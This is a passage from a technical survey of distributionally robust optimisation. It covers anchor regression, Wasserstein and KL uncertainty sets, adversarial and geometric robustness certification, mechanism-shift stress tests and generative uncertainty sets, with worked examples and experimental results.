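| ∞ (causal effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, and a model that uses it has the same error for every shift in $X$. For small shifts, however, this error is larger than that of the model with $\gamma=5$, and it remains larger until $|t|$ exceeds about 3.46. The causal model also protects only against shifts that act on the inputs. In another example, where the shift acts on the hidden variable, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the causal coefficient did worse than every other model in the table at every shift size. Anchor regression handled that shift because the anchor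 had already moved the hidden variable in training.

### Shifts in new directions

Anchor regression's guarantee covers only the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. Along any other direction, the data can't separate the input's effect on the answer from the correlation between the noise terms. Many values of $\beta^*$ then fit the training data equally well, and each implies a different worst-case risk.

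Kostin and colleagues take the largest of these risks. They assume a known bound $C$ on the length of $\beta^*$ and allow new shifts of strength $\gamma'$ in directions given by the orthonormal columns of a matrix $R$. The worst-case risk is then the risk for the known directions plus

$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|_2\big)^2,$$

where $C_{\ker}$ is the greatest possible length of the part of $\beta^*$ that the training data leave undetermined. The two lengths add up because the true response in a new direction may be the opposite of the one the model has learned. If future shifts stay in known directions, the lowest attainable worst-case risk levels off as they grow. In new directions, by contrast, it rises in proportion to $\gamma'$ for large shifts, whatever method the modeller uses. Once $\gamma'$ is large enough, the best model ignores the inputs along the new directions altogether.

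In the earlier one-input example, suppose that training contained no shifts and that the modeller knows only that $\beta^*$ lies between −2 and 2. The worst-case risk is then the ordinary squared error plus $\gamma'(2+|\beta|)^2$. The coefficient that minimises it is 0.8 at $\gamma'=0.25$ and 0 from $\gamma'=0.75$ upwards. At $\gamma'=4$ the worst-case risk is 49.75 for the ERM coefficient of 1.5 and 19 for always predicting 0. Neither model is good, but the data do not support a guarantee better than 19.

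Kostin and colleagues tested the idea on measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells, some of which had one gene suppressed. They chose 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells and predicted each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had a different predictor gene suppressed, which moved the inputs in a direction absent from training.

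When all the test shifts were in the known direction, anchor regression and a related method that also uses changes in variance had the lowest errors. When 33% of cells came from new directions, both already did worse than ordinary least squares. The new method did best there, and its lead grew with the share of new directions. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts grew, while the errors of the earlier robust methods rose considerably. Anchor regression used $\gamma=50$ throughout, and a smaller value would presumably have brought its error closer to that of least squares. Even so, the experiment suggests that a strong robustness penalty is risky when the directions of future shifts are unknown.

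### Wasserstein balls as a budget for movement

The radius $\varepsilon$ of a Wasserstein ball around the training sample limits the average distance that probability moves, so some points may move far while others stay where they are.

The ball is convex because transport plans can be combined. Suppose one plan turns the training sample into $Q_1$ and another turns it into $Q_2$, each moving probability an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Moving a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the probability at every point by the first plan and the rest by the second gives $(1-\lambda)Q_1+\lambda Q_2$, and the average distance is still at most $\varepsilon$.

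The worst case over the ball involves infinitely many possible destinations, but duality reduces it to a problem with one price. In the proof by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, $\lambda$ is the price of moving a unit of probability by a unit of distance, and the worst-case risk equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|\big\}.$$

Each data point moves to the place where the loss minus a penalty for the distance moved is greatest. If the loss is a maximum of $K$ concave functions on a closed convex set, this search splits into $K$ concave maximisations, which gives the finite convex programme mentioned earlier. The programme is linear if the loss is a maximum or minimum of linear functions and the distance is either the sum or the largest of the absolute changes in the coordinates. With either distance, it is also linear if the loss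 is 1 inside a closed polytope and 0 outside it.

For the hinge loss and a linear score, with fixed labels and no limits on the inputs, the worst case over the ball is the average loss plus $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. Penalising large coefficients in this way is therefore a form of DRO. Kuhn and colleagues report that many popular penalties have this kind of interpretation, which helps explain why they work well in practice.

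The two-point example shows how a shared budget differs from a limit on each movement. In the second column, the starting points are further out, at 2 and −2, where the model has a larger margin for error.

| Allowed movement | Worst loss, points at ±1 | Worst loss, points at ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common translation of at most 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Random translation with mean square at most 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
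| Separate movements of at most 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wasserstein ball, average movement at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the points at ±2, moving them by 0.5 in either direction causes no loss. The worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball is still 0.5, although no distribution in the ball attains it. The loss approaches 0.5 as an ever smaller share of the probability moves ever further into the wrong side. Whether such distributions are plausible depends on the application. If the inputs must stay between −3 and 3, the worst case falls to 0.4, which is attained by moving a tenth of the probability from one starting point to the opposite end of the range. For any loss whose slope is at most $L$, the worst case is at most the average loss plus $\varepsilon L$, though *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that a particular loss may stay below that bound.

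If the loss grows faster than the distance, the worst-case expected loss is infinite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a training distribution concentrated at 0 with loss $z^2$. Moving a share $\varepsilon/\rho$ of the probability to the point $\rho$ gives an average movement of exactly $\varepsilon$, the maximum allowed. The expected loss is then $\varepsilon\rho$, which grows without limit as $\rho$ increases. The usual remedy for squared loss is to limit the root-mean-square movement, rather than the average movement, to $\varepsilon$.

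The distance can also reflect which features are likely to change. In *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025) give each feature its own weight in the distance. For a numerical feature, the modeller estimates the probability $\rho$ that it will shift by no more than $u$, and the weight per unit of shift is $-\log(1-\rho)/u$. At 90% confidence, a feature that should stay within 0.5 gets a weight of 4.6, and one that may move by 2 gets 1.15. Labels have infinite weight, so they cannot change. The problem remains convex, but categorical features add one constraint for every combination of categories and every data point. Sun and colleagues avoid this growth by rewriting the constraints as a problem on a graph, which made training up to 408 times faster than the best earlier algorithm. Their worst-case calibration error (the mismatch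 between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) was up to 42% lower than that of the best earlier model. Both figures are the largest gains, and typical gains are smaller. The approach is attractive because a domain expert can answer questions about single features much more easily than choose one radius for all of them.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Adversarial training minimises the average, over the training data, of the worst loss within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each input. Each input moves separately, as in the two-point example, and the problem is also a case of DRO in which the uncertainty set is a $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The distance $W_\infty$, used earlier for changes inside groups, limits how far any probability may move, so moving one point less does not allow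 another to move further. The worst distribution in the ball therefore moves each point to the worst position within $\varepsilon$. Both *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) and *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) use this equivalence.

Squared error for a linear model shows exactly what each kind of movement adds. Let $r_i=y_i-\beta^\top x_i$ be the error on data point $i$, and let $a=\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. If only the inputs move, the worst-case risk has the form

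$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2a\,m+a^2,$$

and only $m$ depends on the kind of movement. For a common translation, $m$ is the absolute value of the average error. For separate movements, it is the average absolute error. For a Wasserstein ball that limits the root-mean-square movement, it is the root-mean-square error, because the worst distribution moves points with large errors further. Each of these is at least as large as the one before. With errors of 0, 0, 3 and −3 and $a=1$, the ordinary risk of 4.5 rises to 5.5 for a common translation, 8.5 for separate movements and about 9.7 for the Wasserstein ball.

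*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) uses this similarity to write Wasserstein DRO for linear regression in a form that generalises the adversarial problem. The paper excludes balls that limit only the average distance, over which the worst-case squared loss is infinite.

For neural networks the inner search is no longer exact, and training against movements can also overfit, leaving the network robust around the training images but much less so around new ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute this to sampling error, which a ball meant only for adversarial changes does not cover. They therefore combine a Wasserstein distance for the movement of inputs with a KL divergence for the sampling error. This reduced the overfitting considerably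 in their experiments.

### Shifted and rotated images

A photograph can move slightly without any change to what it shows. A horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle describe most small movements of a camera, so $\Delta$ is a simple three-dimensional box. However, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that the loss of image classifiers over this box is highly non-concave, with many local maxima far below the highest one. It also found that small rotations and translations consistently reduced accuracy, and that robustness to small changes in pixel values did not imply robustness to movement. Where an image has a sharp edge, a slight shift can turn a white pixel black, which puts the shifted image well outside the set of small pixel changes.

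Gradient methods often stop at a low local maximum of the loss, so a grid search works better. Eleven values for each of the three parameters give 1,331 versions of an image to test, which is feasible, whereas the same grid over the values of 784 pixels would have $11^{784}$ points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search found the most damaging rotations and translations. A full grid for every image is too slow for training, so the paper also used a faster method that draws $k$ random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. With $k=1$, this is ordinary data augmentation.

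A grid search can miss a bad angle between two grid points, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk. Certification gives an upper bound, and it does so by bringing convexity back. As an image rotates, its pixel values trace a curve, which is not a convex set. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, enclose the curve in a polytope:

1. They rotate the image by a few sample angles and, for each pixel, fit one straight line below the sampled values and another above them.
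2. They compute a bound $L$ on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
3. They check the gap at the middle of many small intervals. Within an interval of width $h$ the gap can differ from its value at the middle by at most $Lh/2$, so moving the lines outwards by a sufficient margin makes them valid for every angle.
4. They pass the resulting polytope of images through the network, using linear bounds for each layer. If the correct class always keeps the highest score, the network is right for every angle in the range.

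The polytope also contains images that are not rotations of the original, so a failed proof doesn't mean that the network makes an error. Splitting the range of angles into pieces and enclosing each piece separately reduces this excess. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° either way, this method certified 86% of the images with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces, which is every image that the network classified correctly to begin with. A competing method that builds a tighter polytope around each 6° piece certified 91% but took 28.3 seconds per image instead of 1.14, so it was both slower and less precise than using simpler polytopes around 1° pieces.

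| Images | Transformations | Correct before any change | Certified for all of them | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 1.34 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |

The method that Cohen and colleagues built on took 211 seconds per image for the same digit rotations, though it ran without a graphics card. Each result comes from 100 test images. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network not specially trained for rotations.

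These certificates allow each image to be rotated by a different angle, so they also cover a tilted camera that rotates all images by the same angle. The true worst-case accuracy may be higher in that case. Rotating the whole test set by each angle on a grid and taking the lowest accuracy is enough to estimate it.

Changes of perspective are harder to certify than flat rotations. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested certification for a camera that turns by up to 5° or moves by up to a metre. It certified 61% of digits and 69% of CIFAR-10 images when the camera turned about its viewing axis, but only 5% and 10% when the camera tilted up or down. It certified no traffic-sign images for any of the six movements. The network may still be robust in some of these cases, since 178 of the traffic-sign searches ran out of time.

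A network made robust to one kind of movement is not necessarily robust to another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) tested networks that average features over the whole image, which makes an object's position matter less. This greatly improved robustness to translation but didn't help with rotation or scaling, and one modified network was less stable under rotation than the original. Averaging discards the layout of the features, which a network may need to recognise a rotated object.

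A modeller who expects both known transformations and less predictable changes can combine movement with reweighting. Darzi and Marx (2025), in *Structured Robustness for Distribution Shifts*, apply each known transformation to the whole training sample and place an $f$-divergence ball around the result. The union of these balls is generally not convex, but by the hull theorem this does not affect which model is best. For a fixed model and a short list of transformations, the worst case is easy to compute by solving the convex reweighting problem once for each transformed sample and taking the largest answer. The method did better than the alternatives on synthetic data and images, but the larger set requires more training samples.

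## Shifts in one mechanism or in a fitted model of the data

When a hospital changes its policy on laboratory tests, its patients keep the same ages and diseases, but doctors order tests for different people. A modeller can describe this by changing one conditional distribution and leaving the others alone. In the running example of Thams and colleagues, with age $A$, disease $Y$, test order $O$ and test result $L$, the training distribution is

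$$P(A)\,P(Y\mid A)\,P(O\mid A,Y)\,P(L\mid O,Y),$$

and a new testing policy changes only the third factor.

### From a shift function to a density ratio

Thams and colleagues require the changing factor to be a conditional exponential family. For a variable $W$ that depends on $Z$, this means

$$P(W\mid Z)=g(W)\exp\big(\eta(Z)^\top T(W)-h(\eta(Z))\big),$$

where $T(W)$ is a list of statistics of $W$, $\eta(Z)$ gives their coefficients, and $h$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Normal, Poisson and gamma distributions have this form. So does every distribution of a binary or categorical variable, so the requirement excludes nothing for test orders. There $T(O)=O$ and $\eta(A,Y)$ is the log-odds of a test.

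A shift adds a function $s(Z;\delta)$ to $\eta(Z)$, with $s(Z;0)=0$. Separate changes for healthy patients ($Y=0$) and sick ones ($Y=1$) correspond to $s=\delta_0(1-Y)+\delta_1Y$. The density ratio is then

$$w_\delta(O,A,Y)=e^{s\,O}\;\frac{1+e^{\eta(A,Y)}}{1+e^{\eta(A,Y)+s}}.$$

In a simplified simulation that omits age, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. Setting $\delta_0=2$ raises the testing rate for healthy patients to 73%. Tested healthy patients then get a weight of 2.72, untested healthy patients get 0.37, and sick patients keep a weight of 1.

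Log-odds make it easier to compare changes in the probabilities of rare and common events. An increase of 10 percentage points may be plausible for a probability of 60%, but rarely is for one of 0.01%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises 60% to about 80%, and 0.01% to about 0.027%.

The choice of factors matters too. A modeller could change $P(O\mid Y)$ while fixing the distribution of age given $O$ and $Y$. The calculation would still work, but changing the testing policy would then change the patients' ages, which no real testing policy can do.

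### Why a convex set of shifts leaves a hard search

The model in the simulation labels untested patients as healthy and judges tested patients by their results. A test order counts as evidence of disease, so the model is right about roughly 93% of tested sick patients but only 31% of tested healthy ones. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the testing rates for healthy and sick patients, its error rate is approximately

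$$0.5+0.35\,q_0-0.47\,q_1.$$

The error rate is linear in the rates $q_0=\sigma(-1+\delta_0)$ and $q_1=\sigma(1+\delta_1)$, but it is neither convex nor concave in $\delta$, because $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is convex for negative $t$ and concave for positive $t$.

Suppose that both groups' log-odds change by the same amount $\delta$, anywhere between −2 and 2. The error rate is 25% at $\delta=0$. As $\delta$ increases, the error rate dips slightly until $\delta \approx 0.3$ and then rises to 31% at $\delta=2$. As $\delta$ decreases from 0, it rises to 39% at $\delta=-2$. A local search for the highest error rate that starts at $\delta=1$ stops at 31% and misses the 39%, even though the set of allowed shifts is an interval and therefore convex.

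Using the testing rates as the parameters sometimes removes the difficulty. If $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ have separate limits, the allowed pairs of testing rates form a rectangle, and the worst case is at one of its corners. But if the groups share one $\delta$, the allowed pairs form a curve, which isn't convex.

### What the parameters buy

A modeller could keep convexity, and solve only a small linear programme, by applying a trimming set to the testing decision within each health group. Thams and colleagues show why this may be unwise. If the set allows subpopulations smaller than 27% of each group, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is not a realistic policy.

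With a shift function, the modeller can show the worst case to a doctor, rule out anything implausible and search again. Thams and colleagues illustrate this in three rounds, starting from a model with 75% accuracy.

| Allowed change in the log-odds of a test | Worst policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any change for either group | Test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| Any common change, plus up to 1 either way for sick patients | Test nobody | 50% |
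| A common change of up to 1.05 either way | Test 30% of patients instead of 50% | 69% |

The last figure is much more useful than the first, at least if the doctors are right about which policies could occur, but obtaining it means giving up convexity. Parameters that a domain expert can discuss often enter the distribution nonlinearly, and an approximation or a local search then has to replace exact maximisation. In the last round, a grid search over one parameter is enough, but grid search soon becomes impractical as parameters are added.

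### A quadratic approximation

For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace the expected loss with its second-order Taylor approximation around the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\delta}[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\delta^\top G+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

If one variable $W$ changes and $s(Z;\delta)=\delta$, the coefficients are

$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,T(W)\mid Z)\big],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\epsilon\epsilon^\top\mid Z)\big],\qquad \epsilon=T(W)-\mathbb{E}[T(W)\mid Z].$$

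For laboratory tests, $G$ measures whether the model's loss is higher for tested patients than for untested patients of the same age and health. The modeller can estimate both coefficients from training data by predicting the loss and $T(W)$ from $Z$ and averaging products of the prediction errors. This requires the model's losses but not the model itself.

The remaining task, known as the trust-region problem, is to maximise the quadratic over a ball $\|\delta\|_2\le r$. The matrix $H$ usually has some positive eigenvalues, so the problem is not concave, yet duality still solves it exactly. Take any $\mu\ge0$ that exceeds all the eigenvalues of $H$. Inside the ball, adding $\frac{\mu}{2}(r^2-\|\delta\|^2)$ can't lower the objective, and it makes the objective concave. The maximum of this concave function has a closed form, so

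$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\Big\{\delta^\top G+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta\Big\}\;\le\;\tfrac{\mu}{2}r^2+\tfrac12\,G^\top(\mu I-H)^{-1}G.$$

Minimising these bounds over $\mu$ is a convex problem in one variable, and the smallest bound equals the maximum. The result extends to any single quadratic constraint, so the modeller can allow larger shifts in some directions than in others. It does not extend to a box, where maximum cut is again a special case.

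Thams and colleagues bound the approximation's error by $\frac12\|\delta\|^2$ times the largest change in the curvature $H$ between the training distribution and $P_\delta$. In the linear models used for anchor regression, the curvature is constant, so the approximation is exact. In the testing example with a common $\delta$, it gives an error rate of 31.3% at $\delta=-1$, where the true rate is 30.8%. At $\delta=-2$ it gives 45% instead of 39%, which is within the bound of 20 percentage points. At $\delta=-5$ it gives an impossible error rate of 129%.

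Reweighting the data by $w_\delta$ avoids this bias but can be very noisy. If a standard normal variable shifts by 3 and the loss is the variable itself, the reweighted estimate has about 860 times the variance of the quadratic estimate. For a binary variable such as a test order, the weights vary less, and reweighting stays accurate at shifts where the quadratic estimate is no longer accurate.

### The experiment on generated faces

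In a 2022 experiment, Thams and colleagues generated artificial faces from nine attributes so that they could measure the true effect of a shift. They trained a network to classify gender from the images and used 31 parameters to shift the mechanisms of the other eight attributes, which included baldness, glasses and lipstick. On each of 100 validation sets of 1,000 images, they searched for the worst shift within a ball of radius 2, once with the quadratic approximation and once by maximising the reweighted loss directly.

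The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% under the shifts found with the quadratic, and to 88.9% under those found by reweighting. The quadratic found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 runs and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting. In one typical case, the shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11% and lowered the share of young men who were bald from 38% to 21%.

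The search by reweighting also gave badly misleading predictions. With 31 parameters to adjust, it could put large weights on the few images that the classifier happened to get wrong in that sample. The table also gives average accuracies for larger balls.

| Radius | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Predicted by the quadratic | Predicted by reweighting | Reweighting search: true accuracy | Predicted by reweighting |
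|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The most reliable procedure was to use the quadratic to find the shift and then estimate its effect by reweighting. For the largest balls, though, searching by reweighting found worse shifts, so the quadratic had missed the true worst case. Neither search gives a proven upper limit on the damage a shift can do.

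The method evaluates a model that has already been trained. Training a model against these shifts would put the quadratic problem inside a minimisation over models, and Thams and colleagues leave open whether the combined problem can be made convex or tractable.

### Later stress tests

Changing the attributes' mechanisms doesn't change the images for a given set of attributes, but a new scanner does. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests chest X-ray classifiers on counterfactual images, which represent how an X-ray would have looked with a different scanner or a patient of the other sex. In one comparison with real data from those groups, the tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in performance for 83% of combinations of model and shift, and their average error was smaller than that of classical stress tests. On one dataset performance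 improved after the shift, and only the counterfactual test predicted this.

Some tests use a few shifts chosen in advance instead of searching for them. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), which studies models of physiological signals, changes only the association between the answer and the origin of the data. It reweights the same held-out records so that the association matches the training data, disappears or reverses, while the overall frequencies of answers and origins stay fixed. Any change in performance must then come from the association. This works only if every required combination of answer and origin occurs in the held-out data.

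All these methods assume that the modeller knows which mechanism will change. Data from the new setting may not show which one did. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the same observed change in features can come from a change in the population or from a change in how a system produces the recorded features. It compares importance weighting with optimal transport and finds that each predicts performance accurately only when the mechanism it models changes and the other does not.

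### Knowing that only the inputs or only the labels shift

Even without a detailed mechanism, knowing which part of the distribution stays fixed can prevent needless caution. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, show this with a decision $x$ between −1 and 1 that incurs a loss $cx$. The decision-maker sees a covariate $z$ but not $c$, where $c=z+\epsilon$, and minimises the 80% quantile of the loss given $z$. In training, $z$ and $\epsilon$ are independent standard normal variables. The best decision is −1 if $z$ is above 0.84 and 1 if it is below −0.84. In between, the sign of $c$ is too uncertain, and the cautious choice $x=0$ is best.

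Under covariate shift, the mean of $z$ moves to $s$ while the relation between $c$ and $z$ stays the same, so the old rule is still right however large $s$ is. As $s$ grows, $z$ is more often clearly positive, so the rule makes the safe choice less often.

Now suppose that the decision-maker knows only that the means of $c$ and $z$ may move, and uses a ball large enough to contain this shift. The ball then also contains distributions in which $c$ moves up by $s$ and $z$ moves down by $s$. Those change the expected cost at a given $z$ by $2s$, so the robust decision is 0 whenever $z$ lies within $0.84+2s$ of zero. (The published formula has $\sqrt2\,s$ in place of $2s$, which understates the caution but leads to the same conclusion.)

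Label shift is harder to handle. If the mean of $c$ moves to $s$ and the distribution of $z$ given $c$ stays fixed, the expected cost at a given $z$ rises by $s/2$, so the old rule is wrong. A decision-maker who knows $s$ can correct the rule, but one who knows only that the shift is at most $s$ in either direction must allow for both signs. The table gives the probability of the safe choice $x=0$.

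| Shift $s$ | Covariate shift | Label shift, $s$ known | Label shift, only a limit known | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 77% | 97% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 80% | over 99% |

Most of the benefit under label shift thus comes from knowing the shift, which requires data from the new setting. Cai and colleagues assume that unlabelled covariates are available there and use them to estimate the density ratio. For covariate shift, they train a classifier to distinguish old covariates from new ones. If it assigns probability $p$ to a point being new, and the two samples have equal weight, the ratio at that point is $p/(1-p)$. In a simulation with eight covariates, intervals meant to contain the true cost 80% of the time did so 42% of the time without reweighting and 83% with it.

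The assumed structure can be wrong. In the laboratory example, 27% of untested patients in the training data are sick, but the figure rises to 50% if the hospital stops testing. Treating the new testing policy as covariate shift would give false confidence, because the policy changes the relation between the model's inputs and the disease.

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* uses covariate shift without any data from the new setting. For a predictor $g$, it reweights the training data by functions of the prediction $g(X)$, which leaves the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ unchanged. The mean squared error is the same under all these reweightings exactly when it is the same at every predicted value. This can be checked by looking, for each threshold, only at the cases with predictions below it. The method adds a penalty for departures from equality, and the resulting objective is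 a regularised worst case over the reweightings. Because the weights are functions of $g(X)$, the uncertainty set depends on the predictor, unlike the fixed sets of earlier sections.

### Sets defined by a generative model

Mechanism parameters are hard to write down when nobody has recorded the relevant attributes. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, instead fit a generative model to the training data and let its parameters $\phi$ vary. The generator can be a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data in many small steps, or a variational autoencoder, which decodes data from a short random code. The uncertainty set is

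$$\mathcal{U}=\{P_\phi:\ J(\phi)\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $J$ is the generator's reconstruction loss on the training data. For an autoencoder, only the decoder's parameters vary.

A limit on $J$ also limits $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_\phi)$, up to terms that don't depend on $\phi$. The KL balls described earlier limit the divergence in the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, so they exclude anything absent from training. Suppose children come to make up 10% of the patients at a hospital that has never treated any, while the other patients stay the same. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is only $-\log0.9\approx0.105$, so the new set can include shifts like this one, which no reweighting of the training data can produce.

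That figure would be the same even if the new 10% were nonsense. The constraint ensures that the generator still covers the training data, but it does little to restrict the rest of its output. Whether the additional data are realistic depends mainly on what the generator has learned and how far the search moves it.

The search alternates between two tasks. With the prediction model fixed, it trains the generator to maximise

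$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\phi}[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\mu J(\phi),$$

raising $\mu$ when $J$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lowering it otherwise. The expectation depends on $\phi$ through random samples, so Wen and Yang use methods from reinforcement learning that make high-loss samples more likely. They then generate a data set and train the prediction model on it.

Neither kind of convexity holds here, because the reconstruction loss of a neural network is not convex in $\phi$ and a mixture of two generated distributions is generally not one that the generator can produce. By the hull theorem, the missing mixtures don't affect the worst-case risk, but the non-convex search does affect the value computed for it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), an earlier version of the idea, presents the finite number of parameters as a guarantee of tractability. It is not a guarantee,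 since maximum cut also has finitely many parameters and is NP-hard.

Wen and Yang prove that the error of the inner maximisation falls as $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ updates of $\mu$. Their proof assumes that the generator exactly maximises the penalised objective at every update, which gradient training of a neural network can't ensure. For the prediction model, they prove convergence only to an approximately stationary point, and this result also depends on the accuracy of the inner maximisation. If the generator can only come within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of the true worst-case distribution, and the loss has slope at most $L$ in the data, the error increases by up to $L\Gamma$. A generator that falls short of the maximum gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, whereas a convex dual gives an upper bound.

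The experimental results are nevertheless good. Wen and Yang trained models on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, then tested them on 14 other region-year combinations from California, Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

| Training method | Average squared error | Error on the worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Generative uncertainty set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |
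| Wasserstein ball in a generator's latent space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Generator within a KL ball | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Ordinary training with added generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |

The new method had the lowest error on all 14 test sets. Adding generated data to ordinary training achieved about 60% of its average improvement, and the search for bad distributions accounted for the rest. On the worst test set, the search accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement. Distance from the training data predicted error poorly. Queensland in 2021 was the furthest away in Wasserstein distance, but every method had a lower error there than on Queensland in 2023. *3D-Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of diffusion-based set to train predictors for the quality of the decisions they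 lead to, so the worst distribution is the one under which those decisions perform worst.

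## Choosing the set, and how it fares on real shifts

An uncertainty set should contain the shift that will occur, exclude implausible ones and remain computable, but these demands conflict. Sets based on mechanism shifts or generative models are more realistic than divergence and Wasserstein balls, but harder to compute with. A ball large enough to cover a realistic shift may also include many distributions unrelated to that shift.

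### What else a large ball contains

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, work this out for KL balls. Suppose that a protected group's share of the population changes from $p$ in training to $\pi$ at deployment, and nothing else changes. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

$$\pi\log\frac{\pi}{p}+(1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-p}.$$

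A ball that covers a whole range of shares needs a radius equal to the largest value of this expression over the range.

| Group's share in training | Radius to cover shares of 30–70% | Radius to cover 20–80% | Radius to cover 10–90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.15 |

The formula depends only on the probability of belonging to the group, so it applies equally to any other event with that probability, such as a classifier's errors. A ball of radius 1.15 lets a group's share rise from 20% to 90%, so it also lets a classifier's error rate rise from 20% to 90%. Even the smallest radius in the table, 0.08, allows an error rate of about 38%. But if the classifier is wrong on 20% of each group, changing the groups' shares leaves its error rate at 20%.

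Taturyan and colleagues conclude that the worst case over such a ball says little about demographic shifts, because it depends on unrelated corruptions of the features and labels. Their objection holds, although they go too far in calling these corruptions arbitrary, since the radius limits them and a KL ball can't add unseen data. Group DRO avoids the problem because its set contains only mixtures of the groups. Taturyan and colleagues add that Group DRO cannot change a group's share among positive cases alone, but linear constraints on the weights can describe exactly that shift if the modeller defines groups by both attribute and label.

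A narrow set can also miss part of the real shift. Taturyan and colleagues designed a method that keeps the rate of positive predictions near a target as the group's share changes. They trained it on income data from California and tested it in 11 other states. Its rate stayed closer to the target than any competing method's, but still varied somewhat with the states' racial composition because the states also differ in other ways.

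### What a radius buys

The bound of Li and colleagues makes the trade-off explicit for Wasserstein balls. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the deployment distribution and $d$ the Wasserstein distance, and suppose that the loss of every permitted model has slope at most $L$ in the data. Write $J_P$ and $J_Q$ for the lowest attainable expected losses under the two distributions, and $\mathcal{B}_r$ for the ball of radius $r$ around $P$. Apart from a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$, the DRO model satisfies

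$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}};Z)]-J_Q\;\le\;L\,d(Q,\mathcal{B}_r)+\Lambda_r+(J_P-J_Q).$$

The first term grows with the distance that the ball does not cover. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is the worst-case risk of $\theta_P$, the best model for the training distribution, minus its ordinary expected loss. The remaining terms, $J_P-J_Q$ and the sampling error, do not depend on the radius.

To prove this without sampling error, let $P'$ be any distribution in the ball. The DRO model's loss under $Q$ exceeds its loss under $P'$ by at most $L\,d(Q,P')$, and its loss under $P'$ is at most its worst-case risk. Because the DRO model minimises worst-case risk, its worst-case risk is at most that of $\theta_P$, which is $J_P+\Lambda_r$.

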